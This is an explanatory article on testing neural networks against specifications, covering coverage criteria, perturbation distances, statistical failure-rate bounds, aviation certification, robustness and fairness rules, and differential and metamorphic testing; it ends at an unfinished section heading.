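# Testing neural networks against specifications, and their sensitivity to small changes in inputs and parameters

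## What does testing software against a specification involve, and what is a neural network?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results against a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do, precise enough to judge whether an output is right. Deep neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, are hard to test this way because they rarely come with a full specification, and a tiny change to an input or a stored number can change the output. Researchers have therefore developed other ways to check them, including searches for inputs that cause failures, measures of how much of a network the tests exercise, and mathematical proof. Most of these ideas began with ordinary programs and are easiest to understand on a small one.

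### A small program and its tests

Suppose a parcel company charges by weight, and its scale reports whole kilograms from 0 to 99. A parcel of 1 to 5 kg must cost €5, one of 6 to 20 kg €9, and one of 21 to 30 kg €15. The company refuses everything else. That price list is the specification, and a programmer turns it into this function:

```
fee(w):
    if w < 1 or w > 30:
        return "refused"
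    price = 5
    if w > 5:
        price = 9
    if w > 20:
        price = 15
    return price
```

A test case pairs an input with the output it should produce, such as 12 kg and €9. A collection of test cases is a test suite. The test oracle is whatever determines whether a test's output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. For the fee function, the oracle can look up the weight in the price list and compare the two prices. A program that squares its input is just as easy to test, since the oracle only has to check that the output equals the input times itself. Many programs have no such written rule. As Barr and colleagues observe, a person then has to judge each output, and this manual work limits how much of testing can be automated.

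Testers seldom try every input, so they need a way to choose. *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), describes the common techniques. In equivalence partitioning, the tester divides the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and runs one test per class. The fee function has five classes: 0 kg, 1 to 5 kg, 6 to 20 kg, 21 to 30 kg, and 31 to 99 kg. Tests at 0, 3, 12, 25 and 40 kg cover them all. The tester expects that if one member of a class exposes a defect, any other member would have exposed it too.

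That expectation can be wrong. If the programmer types `w >= 5` instead of the `w > 5` in the code above, all five tests still pass, and every customer with a 5 kg parcel pays €9. Programmers make many of their mistakes at the edges of classes, so boundary-value analysis tests the values on either side of each edge: 0 and 1, 5 and 6, 20 and 21, 30 and 31. The test at 5 kg now fails. A stricter version also tests the next value further into the class. ISTQB gives the example of a condition `x ≤ 10` miscoded as `x = 10`. Tests at 10 and 11 both pass, but a test at 9 fails.

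Tests based on partitions and boundaries depend only on the specification, so they remain useful if someone rewrites the code. Other techniques start from the code. Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that a test suite runs. For the fee function, two tests reach 100%. A 40 kg parcel triggers the refusal, and a 25 kg parcel runs every other line, setting the price to 5, then 9, then 15. Branch coverage is the share of branches taken, so full coverage here requires each `if` condition to be true in some test and false in another. The 25 kg parcel never skips the line `price = 9`, so the suite needs a third test, such as a 3 kg parcel. Full branch coverage guarantees full statement coverage, but not vice versa.

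Tests can cover every branch and still miss a serious mistake. Suppose the programmer types `price = 90` instead of `price = 9`. The tests at 3, 25 and 40 kg all pass, because the 25 kg test runs the faulty line and then overwrites the result, but a 12 kg parcel would cost €90. The defect shows only on a path through the code that no test took. Coverage also doesn't reveal missing code. If the programmer had forgotten the 30 kg limit, tests at 0, 3 and 25 kg would all pass and give full coverage, and the company would ship a 40 kg parcel for €15.

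### Testing and verification

All of these suites test only a sample of the possible inputs. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered testing every input to a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

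Taken literally, the maxim is too strong. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, if a function has only finitely many inputs, testing every one can prove it correct. The fee function has only a hundred possible weights, so a computer can test them all in an instant. The maxim applies in practice when a function has too many inputs to test them all.

Verification covers all the inputs by reasoning about the program's structure. For any weight from 6 to 20 kg, the first condition is false, so the price becomes 5; the second is true, so it becomes 9; the third is false, so the function returns 9. This one argument covers fifteen weights, and if the scale reported fractions, it would cover the infinitely many weights in that range. Four more like it complete the proof. The approach is nearly as old as the programmable computer. Albarghouthi (2021),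 in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, recounts that in 1949 Alan Turing proved that a program for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. He proved a small claim about each instruction and then joined the claims together.

Software testers use the word "verification" broadly. For ISTQB it means any check of a system against its stated requirements, and testing is one way to do it. The literature on neural networks uses the word more strictly. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) reserve it for techniques that give provable guarantees. Such a guarantee shows only that a program meets its specification, so if the price list contains a misprint, a verified program will always charge the misprinted price.

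### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a program too, in the sense that it carries out a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. People choose the layout of those steps, and a training procedure fills in the numbers. Albarghouthi starts from about the smallest possible case:

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

The function max(0, 2x + 1) turns an input of 3 into 7. For an input of −4, 2x + 1 is −7, so the output is 0. The 2 is a weight and the 1 is a bias, and a network's weights and biases together are its parameters. The function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, is called the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. A network needs a nonlinear step like this because, without one, any stack of multiply-and-add operations would be equivalent to a single multiply-and-add operation.

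A typical unit, or neuron, has several inputs. It multiplies each by its own weight, adds the results and a bias, and applies the ReLU:

output = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Neurons are arranged in layers. In a feedforward network, the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, with no loops. A deep network has several layers.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to follow by hand, with two inputs, one layer of three neurons and a single output:

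- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, −x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

With inputs 3 and 2, the three neurons give 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3. With inputs 4 and 9, they give 0, 9 and 0, and the output is 9. The network computes the larger of its two inputs, and a reader can work out why, since h₂ − h₃ always equals x₂ and h₁ adds any amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂. Bollig then gives a second network with the same layout but different numbers, including weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. Each output is close to the larger input, though hardly anyone would guess that from the weights. Trained networks look like the second one, and they can have millions of parameters.

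Many networks are classifiers. An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as input, and its last layer produces one score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. A final function called softmax often converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. If the classes are chair, television and couch and the scores are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is "chair". Scores of 1.01, 1 and 0 would give the same label by a much smaller margin.

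Training sets a network's parameters using examples. Engineers collect inputs paired with the right answers, such as photographs that people have labelled, and give the network random initial parameters. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answers. It then uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process many thousands of times.

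A network can do well on its training examples by fitting their peculiarities, so engineers hold some examples back and measure accuracy on those. If the network labels 9,700 of 10,000 held-out photographs correctly, its accuracy is 97%. In software testing terms, the held-out photographs are a test suite, and the human labels are an oracle for those 10,000 inputs. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) note in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that machine-learning researchers usually use "testing" to mean this estimate of accuracy, made while they are building the model. Software testers use the word more broadly, to include robustness, reliability, efficiency, and how the trained component behaves alongside the rest of a system.

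A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes text as input and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its layers are more elaborate than those above, but at each step it resembles a classifier whose classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the network, after "So long and thanks for", gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it reaches a special end marker or a length limit. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop in detail. The same question should get the same answer if the software always picks the most probable token, but the answers vary from run to run if it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The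 main part of training needs no human labels, because the next token in any existing text serves as the right answer.

### Measuring a small change

A perturbation is a small change to an input or to the parameters. Researchers define "small" by choosing a way to measure distance and a maximum size for the change, written ε (epsilon).

Take an image of three grey pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. The original is (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) and the altered version is (0.53, 0.16, 0.80), so the pixels have changed by 0.03, −0.04 and 0. Two distances are in common use:

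- The maximum-change distance, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.04.
- The Euclidean distance, written L₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

With ε = 0.04, the altered image is within the bound under the maximum-change distance but outside it under the Euclidean distance. Huang and colleagues call the set of all inputs within the bound the neighbourhood of the original. For an image with three pixels, the neighbourhood is a cube with sides of length 2ε centred on the original under the maximum-change distance, and a ball of radius ε under the Euclidean distance.

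How much change a given ε allows depends on which distance it limits. If every value in an image shifts by 0.04, the maximum-change distance is 0.04 whatever the image's size, but the Euclidean distance grows with the square root of the number of values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. Under the maximum-change distance, ε = 0.5 is enough to turn a uniform mid-grey photograph of that size into any picture at all. Under the Euclidean distance, the same ε spread evenly over the photograph shifts each value by about 0.001. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so many experiments give ε as a fraction such as 8/255 (about 0.03), which under the maximum-change distance lets each value move by at most eight steps.

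Both distances only roughly approximate what a person would notice. For example, shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes nothing that matters to a viewer, but the maximum change can be close to 1 if the photograph has a dark area next to a bright one.

The same distances work for parameters, treated as one long list of numbers. In Bollig's second network, lowering one weight from 1.13 to 1.10 is a perturbation of size 0.03 by either distance. For the inputs 4 and 9, this lowers the output from 9.026 to 8.799.

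## Why do these tests say so little about a trained network?

Testing the fee function worked because four conditions held, and a typical trained network meets none of them. The company had a price list, the function treated parcels in the same weight band alike, each decision in the program appeared as a line of code, and a programmer could correct a wrong price without changing the others.

### Nobody can write the rule

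Engineers usually train a network because they can't write down the rule it should follow. People recognise pedestrians easily, but nobody has written a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixel brightness that covers people who are crouching, carrying umbrellas or half hidden behind a van. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that no text or model can describe how a runway might look in every kind of weather and light and through every sensor. Developers instead collect millions of images and hope that these cover what the written requirements leave out.

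The tester then has no oracle for most inputs. This oracle problem is older than deep learning. Marijan and Gotlieb trace the idea of a "non-testable" system to a 1982 paper by the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker. Ordinary programs can have the problem too, such as one written to calculate a number nobody knows, but for networks it is the normal situation. Human labels cover only some of the photographs a network will have to handle, and good labels can be hard to get. Even a security expert has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it, as Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepXplore*, an early attempt to bring software-testing methods to neural networks.

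A question to a language model may have many good answers, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that which ones are good can depend on whether a product manager or a technical lead is asking. The oracle therefore has to accept a range of answers and still reject the bad ones. The oracle can also be wrong. Every test run uses it but nobody tests it, so its faults go unnoticed, according to *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026).

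### Similar inputs can get different answers

A test at 12 kg was enough for every parcel from 6 to 20 kg because the program treated them all alike. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses the term "uniformity hypothesis" for the assumption that a program treats all inputs in a class alike.

An image classifier can handle similar inputs differently even within a class that looks natural, such as photographs of sharks. Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, show a photograph that a publicly distributed classifier correctly labelled as a white shark. When they flipped the picture left to right, the classifier labelled it "washbasin". Pei and colleagues found a similar failure in a network that steers a car. It correctly turned left on one image of a road, but on a slightly darker copy it turned right, into the guardrail.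 A deliberate search can find failures caused by changes too small for a person to see.

Smaller classes would help if testers knew where the boundaries were. The boundaries in the fee function came from the price list, so a tester could try 5 and 6 kg without looking at the code. A network's boundaries come from training and no document lists them, so testers don't know which values to try in a boundary-value analysis. Wiesbrock uses a weaker hypothesis, that the members of a class have roughly the same failure rate, but concedes that even this is hardly possible to achieve systematically with realistic resources.

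### One input can run all the code

Most of the code that runs a network multiplies and adds in the same order for every input. In most of the systems Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly chosen input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

Tests with full line coverage can miss a wrong weight, as Bollig's first small network shows. The network returns the larger of two numbers using three neurons, and the third computes max(0, −x₂). Suppose someone enters −5 as the weight instead of −1. The inputs 3 and 2 run every line and still give the right answer, as do 4 and 9, because the third neuron outputs zero whenever x₂ is positive. But for −1 and −2, the network returns −9 instead of −1.

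Each ReLU in a network is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. A combination of these states across the network is called an activation pattern. It corresponds roughly to a path through an ordinary program, because the network computes one linear formula for all the inputs that share a pattern. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so the upper limit for each of these networks is 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number.

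Few of these patterns may ever occur. Bollig's network has three ReLUs and so eight conceivable patterns, but x₂ can't be both positive and negative, and only four of the eight occur (leaving aside inputs exactly on an edge). Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, looked at how many patterns larger networks reach. For N neurons and a much smaller number of inputs d, their estimate of the average is at most about

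N^d / d!

They proved a bound of this form for networks with random parameters. They also counted the patterns on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space while networks trained on handwritten digits, and the count stayed near N²/2, the formula's value for d = 2. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, so the estimate for them is 300⁵/120, or about 20 billion. That is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰, but still far too many to check against an oracle one at a time. For networks that take photographs, which have thousands of inputs, the estimate is too large to make checking practical.

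### What aviation rules require of code

Civil aviation takes code coverage unusually seriously. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada use its main software standard, DO-178C, when they approve airborne software. The standard sets different demands for five levels of software, from A, the most critical, to E (*Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, 2023). Its central requirement is traceability, according to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023). Developers must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines and the test results, to ensure that every requirement is implemented and all the code has a purpose.

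They must also measure how much of the code those tests run. A NASA tutorial on the previous version of the standard, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, sets out the scheme, which DO-178C kept:

- Levels A to C need statement coverage.
- Levels A and B also need decision coverage, which is much the same as branch coverage.
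- Level A also needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), meaning that the tests show each condition changing the outcome of its decision on its own.

The first line of the fee function has a decision with two conditions, `w < 1 or w > 30`. A test at 0 kg makes the decision true and a test at 12 kg makes it false. These two tests are enough for decision coverage, but they would still pass if the programmer had left out `w > 30`. MC/DC requires a third test, such as 40 kg. Only the second condition differs between the 12 kg and 40 kg tests, and the outcome changes with it.

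For n conditions, MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that real airborne software has contained expressions with more than 36 conditions. For 36 conditions, MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests, while trying every combination at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years.

Testers measure code coverage to find functions that nobody intended. They write their tests from the requirements, so if some code never runs, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't include. In a network, unintended behaviour lies in the parameters, and the same arithmetic runs whether the answer is right or wrong. Coverage therefore reaches 100% almost at once and gives no evidence about whether the network has unintended behaviour. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which prepared a network for level C,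 left the source-code objectives out of its analysis because code generated from a network raises no special difficulty under the standard.

Traceability causes more trouble. Durand and colleagues explain that a model may have millions of parameters, that different subsets matter for different inputs, and that no parameter comes from a requirement. An inspector can find out why a line of hand-written code is there but can't trace a weight of 1.13 to the requirement it implements. Vidot and colleagues add that training may introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent. Regulators and industry groups have therefore begun writing separate guidance for machine learning.

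### A wrong answer has no line to fix

If the fee function charges €90 for a 12 kg parcel, the programmer finds the line `price = 90` and deletes the zero. This changes the fee only for parcels of 6 to 20 kg. But Wiesbrock observes that when a network labels a cat as a dog, nobody can point to where it went wrong.

Changing a parameter to correct one output also changes the outputs for other inputs. For example, the one-neuron network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) returns 7 for an input of 3. If the right answer is 8, raising the bias from 1 to 2 corrects the error, but it also adds 1 to the output for every other input above −0.5. Retraining a full-sized network on its mistakes makes small adjustments of this kind to many parameters at once.

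Retraining a network on the failures that testing finds often improves it. Pei and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 3% this way. But retraining can also make a network worse on other inputs. Ahuja and colleagues trained a network on ordinary handwritten digits, and it classified 99.26% of ordinary test digits correctly. When they added rotated digits to the training, with the rotation set at 90 degrees, accuracy on the same test digits fell to 98.72%, an increase from 74 errors per 10,000 to 128. Adding slightly shifted digits instead gave an accuracy of 99.28%. Marijan and Gotlieb warn that when several models feed into one another, retraining one can affect the others, so improving one component doesn't guarantee a better system.

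It is hard even to count a network's faults, because a thousand wrong answers might have a thousand causes or only one. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, group misclassified images that resemble one another and count each group as a single fault. Their count depends on the reasonable assumption that similar mistakes have the same cause.

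### How many passes are enough?

The remaining option is to treat the network as a device with an unknown failure rate and estimate that rate from a sample. Hayhurst and colleagues rejected this approach for ordinary software in 2001, writing that statistical quality assurance works well for physical devices but not for programs. They gave this as one reason for relying on coverage. For neural networks, however, Wiesbrock argues that only statistics can determine how well one works.

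Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of inputs and the tests are independent. The chance that N tests in a row all pass is (1 − p)^N. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs a run of passes so long that a network failing at rate p would manage it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the exact formula to plan tests of software that estimates the age of customers at shop tills. The first three rows below are the paper's cases, with the number of tests rounded up to a whole number.

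| Failure rate to rule out (p) | Tests needed, all passed | 3/p |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 600 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 3 billion |

At one test per second, the last row would take 95 years. A single failure ends the run, but the tester can still make a claim by using a larger sample and allowing for some failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives an example with 100,000 images of stop signs. To claim with 99.99% confidence that a network misses at most 0.2% of stop signs, the tester must see fewer than 149 misses in the sample, although 0.2% of 100,000 is 200.

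The arithmetic depends on the tests being independent. A thousand consecutive video frames of one street amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests. The measured accuracy also depends on the mix of inputs. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Neither has made a mistake, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would see 90.7%. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues left young children out of their tests for a similar reason. The software would almost certainly get them right, which would inflate the result.

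The claim also covers only the tested network. If engineers retrain it after a failure, they have a new network with an unknown failure rate, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

### Average and worst cases

Even a perfectly representative sample measures only how often a network fails in ordinary use. It can miss rare inputs that reliably cause failure. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019), a post from the AI company DeepMind, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues describe this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. Their example is a set of agents trained to navigate three-dimensional mazes. On average, the agents did as well as people. Random sampling almost never found a maze where they were likely to fail, but a search aimed at failures found some. The agents kept failing even after the researchers simplified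 these mazes by removing many of the walls.

Programmers have long known the value of aiming tests at likely failures. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives the example of a bug that appears in 1% of runs. A programmer needs 458 clean runs to be 99% confident that a fix worked. If a better-aimed test makes the bug appear in 30% of runs, 13 clean runs are enough.

The worst case matters most when someone is trying to cause a failure. If a network fails on one input in a million, a user who sends a thousand ordinary inputs will probably never see a failure, but an attacker who finds one of the bad inputs can use it every time. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) points out that finding n inputs that cause failure shows that at least n exist, while security requires knowing that at most n exist. The 3/p rule doesn't provide that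 upper bound, because it limits only how often failures occur on inputs drawn at random from the tested distribution, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

### Where conventional tests still work

Some of these complaints also apply to ordinary programs. The fee function jumps from €9 to €15 between 20 and 21 kg, so a small change in its input can make a large difference. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program with a bug that appears only when the input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef, one of about 4.3 billion values that fit in 32 bits. Random testing would almost certainly miss it. Unlike a network, though, such a program contains a line that compares the input with that number. A programmer can read that line, and a branch-coverage tool will show that no test has made the comparison true.

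A network is also only one part of a larger program, and conventional methods suit the rest. Other code loads the images, scales the brightness values, runs the training and passes the label to the next component. If that code swaps the red and blue values in every photograph, accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. A simple test with a known image will find the mistake. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) lists such checks, including whether data are complete and correctly formatted, whether each transformation does what it should, and whether the pipeline recovers after a failure.

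Statistical testing of the network is often enough when nobody is attacking it. Goodfellow and Papernot accept that tests on naturally occurring inputs are sufficient for traditional uses of machine learning, and a known error rate is tolerable in a program that sorts holiday photographs. Such testing can also be enough for some safety-related uses, provided that other systems guard against mistakes. In an illustrative analysis of an automated landing system, Durand and colleagues allow one failure in 10,000 approaches for runway detection, whose output other systems monitor. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. For the aircraft's pitch angle, where an error could be catastrophic, they allow one failure in a billion.

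## What can take the place of a full specification?

Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel brightness, but a photograph of a pedestrian still shows one after it is slightly darkened. This second fact is a partial specification. It is precise enough to show that some outputs are wrong, though it doesn't determine the right output for every input.

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, survey the partial specifications that researchers have written for networks. Many have the same form as the specifications of ordinary programs, with a condition on the input and a condition on the output:

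for every input x: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))

Here f(x) is the program's output. For the fee function, P could be "the parcel weighs 6 to 20 kg" and Q "the fee is €9". Five statements like this make up the whole price list. For a network, people write such statements only for inputs where they know something about the correct output.

### Rules for a single network

Much of the research concerns local robustness. The rule starts from one input x, such as a photograph of a chair, and requires the label to stay the same throughout its neighbourhood:

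for every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then label(x′) = label(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. For the three-pixel image (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), using the maximum-change distance with ε = 0.04, the rule covers every image whose first pixel is between 0.46 and 0.54, second between 0.16 and 0.24, and third between 0.76 and 0.84. Testers don't have to label any of these images. But if the network classifies the chair as a television, the rule only requires it to classify the nearby images as televisions too, so testers usually start from inputs that the network classifies correctly.

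Researchers pick individual inputs and check the neighbourhood of each. Requiring the same stability around every possible input, which Seshia and colleagues call global robustness, is too strict when the output is a label. For example, a photograph of a chair can be blended into one of a couch in 25 equal steps. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so no value changes by more than 0.04 in any step. If the network were robust at ε = 0.04 around every image, the label could never change along the way, and the couch would be labelled a chair. The same argument applies to any two images, so only a network that gives every image the same label could meet the requirement.

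Monotonicity requires the output to move in a known direction when an input increases. In Seshia and colleagues' example, a network that approves one loan applicant should also approve an otherwise identical applicant with a higher income. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) treats monotonicity as a safety property of a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. If the estimate fell as the landing speed rose, the network would be wrong, whatever the true distance was.

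The manufacturer Collins Aerospace has written several kinds of rule for one application. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe a network that estimates the remaining useful life of aircraft parts such as bearings. The maintenance crew has no way of knowing the true figure in advance, so an exact oracle is out of reach. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the properties that Collins proposed for three versions of the network:

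- Robustness: if between 2 and 16 of the input values change by 5% to 40%, the estimate must stay close to what it was.
- Monotonicity: if inputs shift by 5% to 20% in a given direction, the estimate must move the expected way.
- If-then ranges: if the inputs lie within certain ranges, the estimate must lie within an expected range.

An if-then rule might require that a bearing with low vibration throughout the period gets an estimate of at least 500 hours. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied also have rules of this form.

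The Collins rules cover only a small part of what the network does. The robustness and monotonicity rules apply around points picked at random from a test set. Each network takes 400 to 800 input values, so a rule that lets 16 vary keeps at least 96% of them fixed. EASA, the European aviation regulator, worked with Collins to apply mathematical verification to this kind of estimator and reported in 2023 that the tools still needed to scale better.

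Physics can also supply the rule. In one problem that Ladner and colleagues describe, a network predicts the best way to run a power grid. A tester may not know the best solution but does know that the power entering each junction must equal the power leaving it, and that no line may carry more than its limit. A network's predictions rarely satisfy such equations exactly, so the specification requires the worst violation to stay within a set tolerance.

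### Fairness

Fairness rules mostly concern networks that make decisions about people. Seshia and colleagues describe several, which for loans would work like this:

- Individual fairness: similar applicants get similar decisions.
- Demographic parity: the probability of approval doesn't depend on a sensitive attribute, such as sex.
- Counterfactual fairness: the applicant would have got the same decision if the sensitive attribute had been different.

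Counterfactual fairness needs a model of cause and effect. If sex affects what an employer pays, changing only the sex on an applicant's form doesn't describe the applicant as they would have been, because their pay would also have been different.

Some of these rules can conflict with accuracy. Suppose 90% of one group of applicants would repay a loan and 80% of another. A network that predicted repayment perfectly would approve the two groups at those different rates, which would break demographic parity. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether accuracy or parity matters more, because testing can't determine that.

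The rules also differ in how many runs it takes to show a violation. One run can show that a network violates an if-then range, but showing a violation of monotonicity takes two, because the tester has to compare their outputs. Demographic parity concerns rates, so checking it takes a sample of applicants and raises the same sampling problems as estimating a failure rate.

### Requirements for the whole system

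When a network is one component of a machine, engineers can write the specification for the machine instead. Seshia and colleagues use the example of an automatic braking system, in which a network looks for obstacles in camera images and a controller works the brakes. The requirement is:

at all times: if the car is moving, then its distance from every object > Δ

where Δ is the minimum safe distance. Nobody needs a definition of "pedestrian" to check this, only a way to measure distance. The requirement also separates the network's serious mistakes from its harmless ones. If it labels a van as a lorry and the car stops in time, the mistake doesn't matter.

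However, testers need a test track or a simulation of the road, the traffic and the car. A violation also doesn't show whether the network or the controller was at fault. Seshia and colleagues have derived conditions on the images from requirements like this one, but they describe the results as guidance on where to look for failures, not as a specification for the network. The requirement is partial in another way, since a car that never moves satisfies it.

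### Comparing several networks

Differential testing runs several programs built for the same job on the same input and checks whether their outputs differ. Pei and colleagues' DeepXplore uses it to find failures in networks. If three networks label a photograph "white shark" and a fourth labels it "washbasin", at least one of them is wrong, and the tester knows this without a human label.

Suppose two classifiers disagree on 8% of a set of photographs, each with one right label. At least one classifier is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates on that set add up to at least 8%, and the worse classifier is wrong on at least 4%.

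However, the rate of disagreement does not put an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 5% of photographs. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on at least 9.5% of photographs and are both wrong on only 0.25%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, and a differential test finds none of the errors. Shared mistakes are likely when networks learn from the same data. If the people who labelled a public collection of photographs confused two species of shark, any network trained on it will tend to confuse them too.

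Disagreement is also weaker evidence when a question has several acceptable answers. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier attempt to find flaws in OpenAI's written rules for its language models by giving dilemmas to several models and looking for disagreements. Models may disagree because their developers trained them differently, even if the rules are sound. The method also misses a flaw if all the models happen to resolve it in the same way.

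### Comparing a network with itself

Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester runs it on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as expected. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) credits T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu with proposing the method in 1998 to work around the oracle problem.

Bollig's first small network, for example, returns the larger of two numbers, so their order shouldn't matter. Suppose again that someone has entered −5 instead of −1 as the third neuron's weight. The inputs −1 and −2 then give −9, and the same numbers in the opposite order give −5. Because the outputs differ, a tester can conclude that the network is faulty without knowing what either output should have been.

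The rule the tester checks is called a metamorphic relation. It has an input relation (here, the second pair of numbers is the first pair reversed) and an output relation (the outputs are equal). *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, divides a test into four steps. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to answer "entailment" if one sentence follows from another, "contradiction" if it can't be true given the other, and "neutral" otherwise.

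1. **Choose a source input.** This was a sentence about a man playing, together with the claim that he was performing.
2. **Transform it into a follow-up input.** A second language model, Hermes 2, paraphrased the text. The instructions to GPT-4 stayed the same, so that only the text differed.
3. **Run the network on both.** GPT-4 answered "neutral" to the source input and "entailment" to the follow-up.
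4. **Check the output relation.** A paraphrase should get the same answer as the original. These answers differ, so the test fails.

If the paraphrase kept the meaning, at least one of the two answers is wrong. A person can see that "neutral" is correct, since the man might have been playing at home, but the test didn't require anyone to know the correct answer.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which presents the software behind the study, gives another case, in which the only change was extra spaces. GPT-4o read a passage that gave "cirque" as the name for the area where a glacier forms. It was then asked what geological features glaciers form, and told to use only the passage. It answered "unknown", which is right because the passage doesn't say. After the tool added some spaces to the text, it answered "cirque". *LLMORPH* explains the error by saying that glaciers don't form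 cirques. That is wrong, since glaciers carve them out, but the test still exposed the inconsistency.

A relation that suits one task may not suit another. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review shouldn't change its label. This is reasonable if the labels are positive, neutral and negative. But if the network scores how positive a review is, a stronger word should be allowed to raise the score, as Cho and colleagues point out for "great" and "superb". Some relations require the answer to change. If a model infers that Ann is Bob's mother, swapping the names in the question should change its answer from "mother" to "child".

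### Half a million tests of language models

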